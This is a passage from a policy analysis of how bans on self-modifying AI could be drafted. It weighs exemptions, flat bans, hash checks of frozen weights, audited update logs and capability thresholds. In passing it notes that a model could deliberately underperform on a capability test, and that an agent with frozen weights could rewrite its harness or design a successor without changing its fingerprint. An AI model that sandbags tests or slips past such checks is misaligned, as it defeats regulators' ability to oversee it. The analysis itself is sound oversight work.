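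The main drawback of requiring approved plans is the review workload. If every thermostat needed one, the agency would spend most of its time reviewing thermostat plans. Requiring plans only for systems above a capability threshold would avoid that.

### Exempting uses

The fifth wording does well in the table partly because its list of exemptions covers all three harmless systems. Drafters would probably forget others, such as echo cancellers. An agent that fine-tuned itself to write better ad campaigns could also qualify for the advertising exemption. If drafters added software development to the list to spare Composer, they would exempt the agents most able to improve AI.

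Scher and colleagues' restrictions on research permit work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, only if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. This is safer than exempting a whole industry, but someone has to decide which capabilities count as general.

An exemption based on what a system outputs might be easier to check. A click model produces a probability, a spam filter produces a score, and a recommender produces a list of items. None of them can write training code. Such an exemption would also cover thermostats without naming them. But a language model also works by repeatedly choosing from a fixed list of words and parts of words, so the text would have to exclude systems whose choices combine into prose, code or commands.

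### The case for a flat rule

Each exemption gives companies a reason to relabel what they do. A laboratory could describe an agent's fine-tuning as scheduled maintenance, divide it into small runs or call it advertising. The lawyer on LessWrong expects companies' in-house lawyers to look for such grey areas, and compares this with multinationals that avoid tax without technically evading it. A flat ban on changing the weights of deployed models would leave those lawyers much less to argue about.

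tsvibt (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, had asked how a law could define AGI at all, and whether vague definitions are really a problem when the law uses them all the time. The lawyer replies that society can absorb a wrong verdict in an ordinary criminal case, but not a mistake that ends civilisation. The post also warns that companies may treat fines as a business expense. The Sanders-Casar bill has a stronger deterrent. According to Sanders and Casar, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Such penalties also make an unclear boundary more frightening for an engineer who runs a harmless recommender.

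A frozen model is also easy to check with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint. An inspector can record the model's fingerprint at release and compute it again a year later. If the two match, the weights are almost certainly identical. A model that updates every minute has 1,440 fingerprints a day, so a mismatch is expected and shows only that the model has changed.

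In the LessWrong discussion of *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, one reader favoured starting with an "overly broad" definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves, because waiting for a precise one could leave too little time to act and allow opposition to grow.

A ban on self-modifying AI with no exceptions would outlaw software that people use every day. Officials would probably ignore most violations or issue waivers, and companies with good lobbyists would get waivers first. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty's definition of AI may be too broad, and say it shouldn't apply to obviously safe systems such as spellcheck. If the drafters expect exceptions, it is better to write them into the law than to leave them to case-by-case waivers.

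A flat rule also misses much of its target. An agent with frozen weights can rewrite its harness or design a successor, and the fingerprint of its weights will still match. Another reader in the same discussion compared the problem to the US ban on assault weapons, which the reader said targeted largely cosmetic features while leaving more powerful hunting rifles legal. Online learning could likewise be easy to identify but a poor indicator of danger.

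### Checking a model that changes

Inspectors can check a changing model if its operator logs every update. Each entry would contain the training data, the code, any random seeds, and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. Each update's starting fingerprint would have to match the last one's final fingerprint, so that any unrecorded change would show. The inspector would pick updates at random and rerun them. Scher and colleagues include rerunning declared work among their methods for verifying how companies use chips.

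If a share $f$ of the log entries is false and the inspector reruns $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 1% of entries were false, rerunning 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Rerunning one minute of the larger recommender's training would take about two hours on a single H100 chip at a realistic speed, so 300 reruns would take about 600 chip-hours, which is cheap for a large company. But the same check would almost certainly miss a single false entry among the 525,600 made in a year.

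Exact reruns like those of Microsoft's Decision Service are also harder when many chips train in parallel, because small differences in the order of calculations can change the result. Inspectors might have to accept close matches, which would make cheating somewhat easier. The operator would also have to keep users' data long enough to rerun the updates, so users would lose some privacy.

A matching fingerprint means that the weights haven't changed, and a successful rerun means that an update was the one declared. Neither establishes that a model is safe. Frozen weights are simpler to verify, but continual updates can also be inspected.

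### Which wording fits which aim

The people proposing these bans want different things, so no single wording suits all of them. Khanna has described his target in several ways. In the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026), he objects to AI that is "able to improve itself and exceed human capability". A click model arguably meets both conditions at its one task. His remarks make much more sense if he means general capability and improvement without human direction.

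| Proposal | Stated aim | Closest wording | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's planned bill | Stop AI that no longer depends on people for its training | Exempt updates where people fix the objective, data rule and limits | Companies lose some harmless automation |
| IDAIS red line | No self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Change plan with a ceiling on capability | An agency must review plans and tests |
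| Sanders-Casar bill | Prevent superintelligence and stop AI from replacing people in developing AI | Threshold based on ability to do AI research | The ban may cover coding tools already in use |
| MIRI's treaty | Stop development well before superintelligence | Compute threshold that includes original training, with an exemption for narrow systems | The threshold must keep falling |

Combining two limits would probably serve Khanna, Sanders and Casar best. The law could apply only to systems that can do substantial AI research on their own, and it could forbid those systems from controlling the design, testing or approval of updates to themselves or their successors. Click models, recommenders and spam filters would need no paperwork. A coding model above the threshold could keep learning from its users under a plan that people controlled. It could suggest a round of fine-tuning, but people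 would have to choose the data and tests and approve the release.

This wording depends heavily on the capability test. Ordinary coding assistants would need approval if the threshold is too low, and the ban would begin too late if the threshold is too high or a model deliberately underperforms. A compute threshold could serve as a backup by triggering a test instead of a ban. The operator of the larger recommender would then have to show periodically that the system still can't do AI research, which would cost far less than freezing it.
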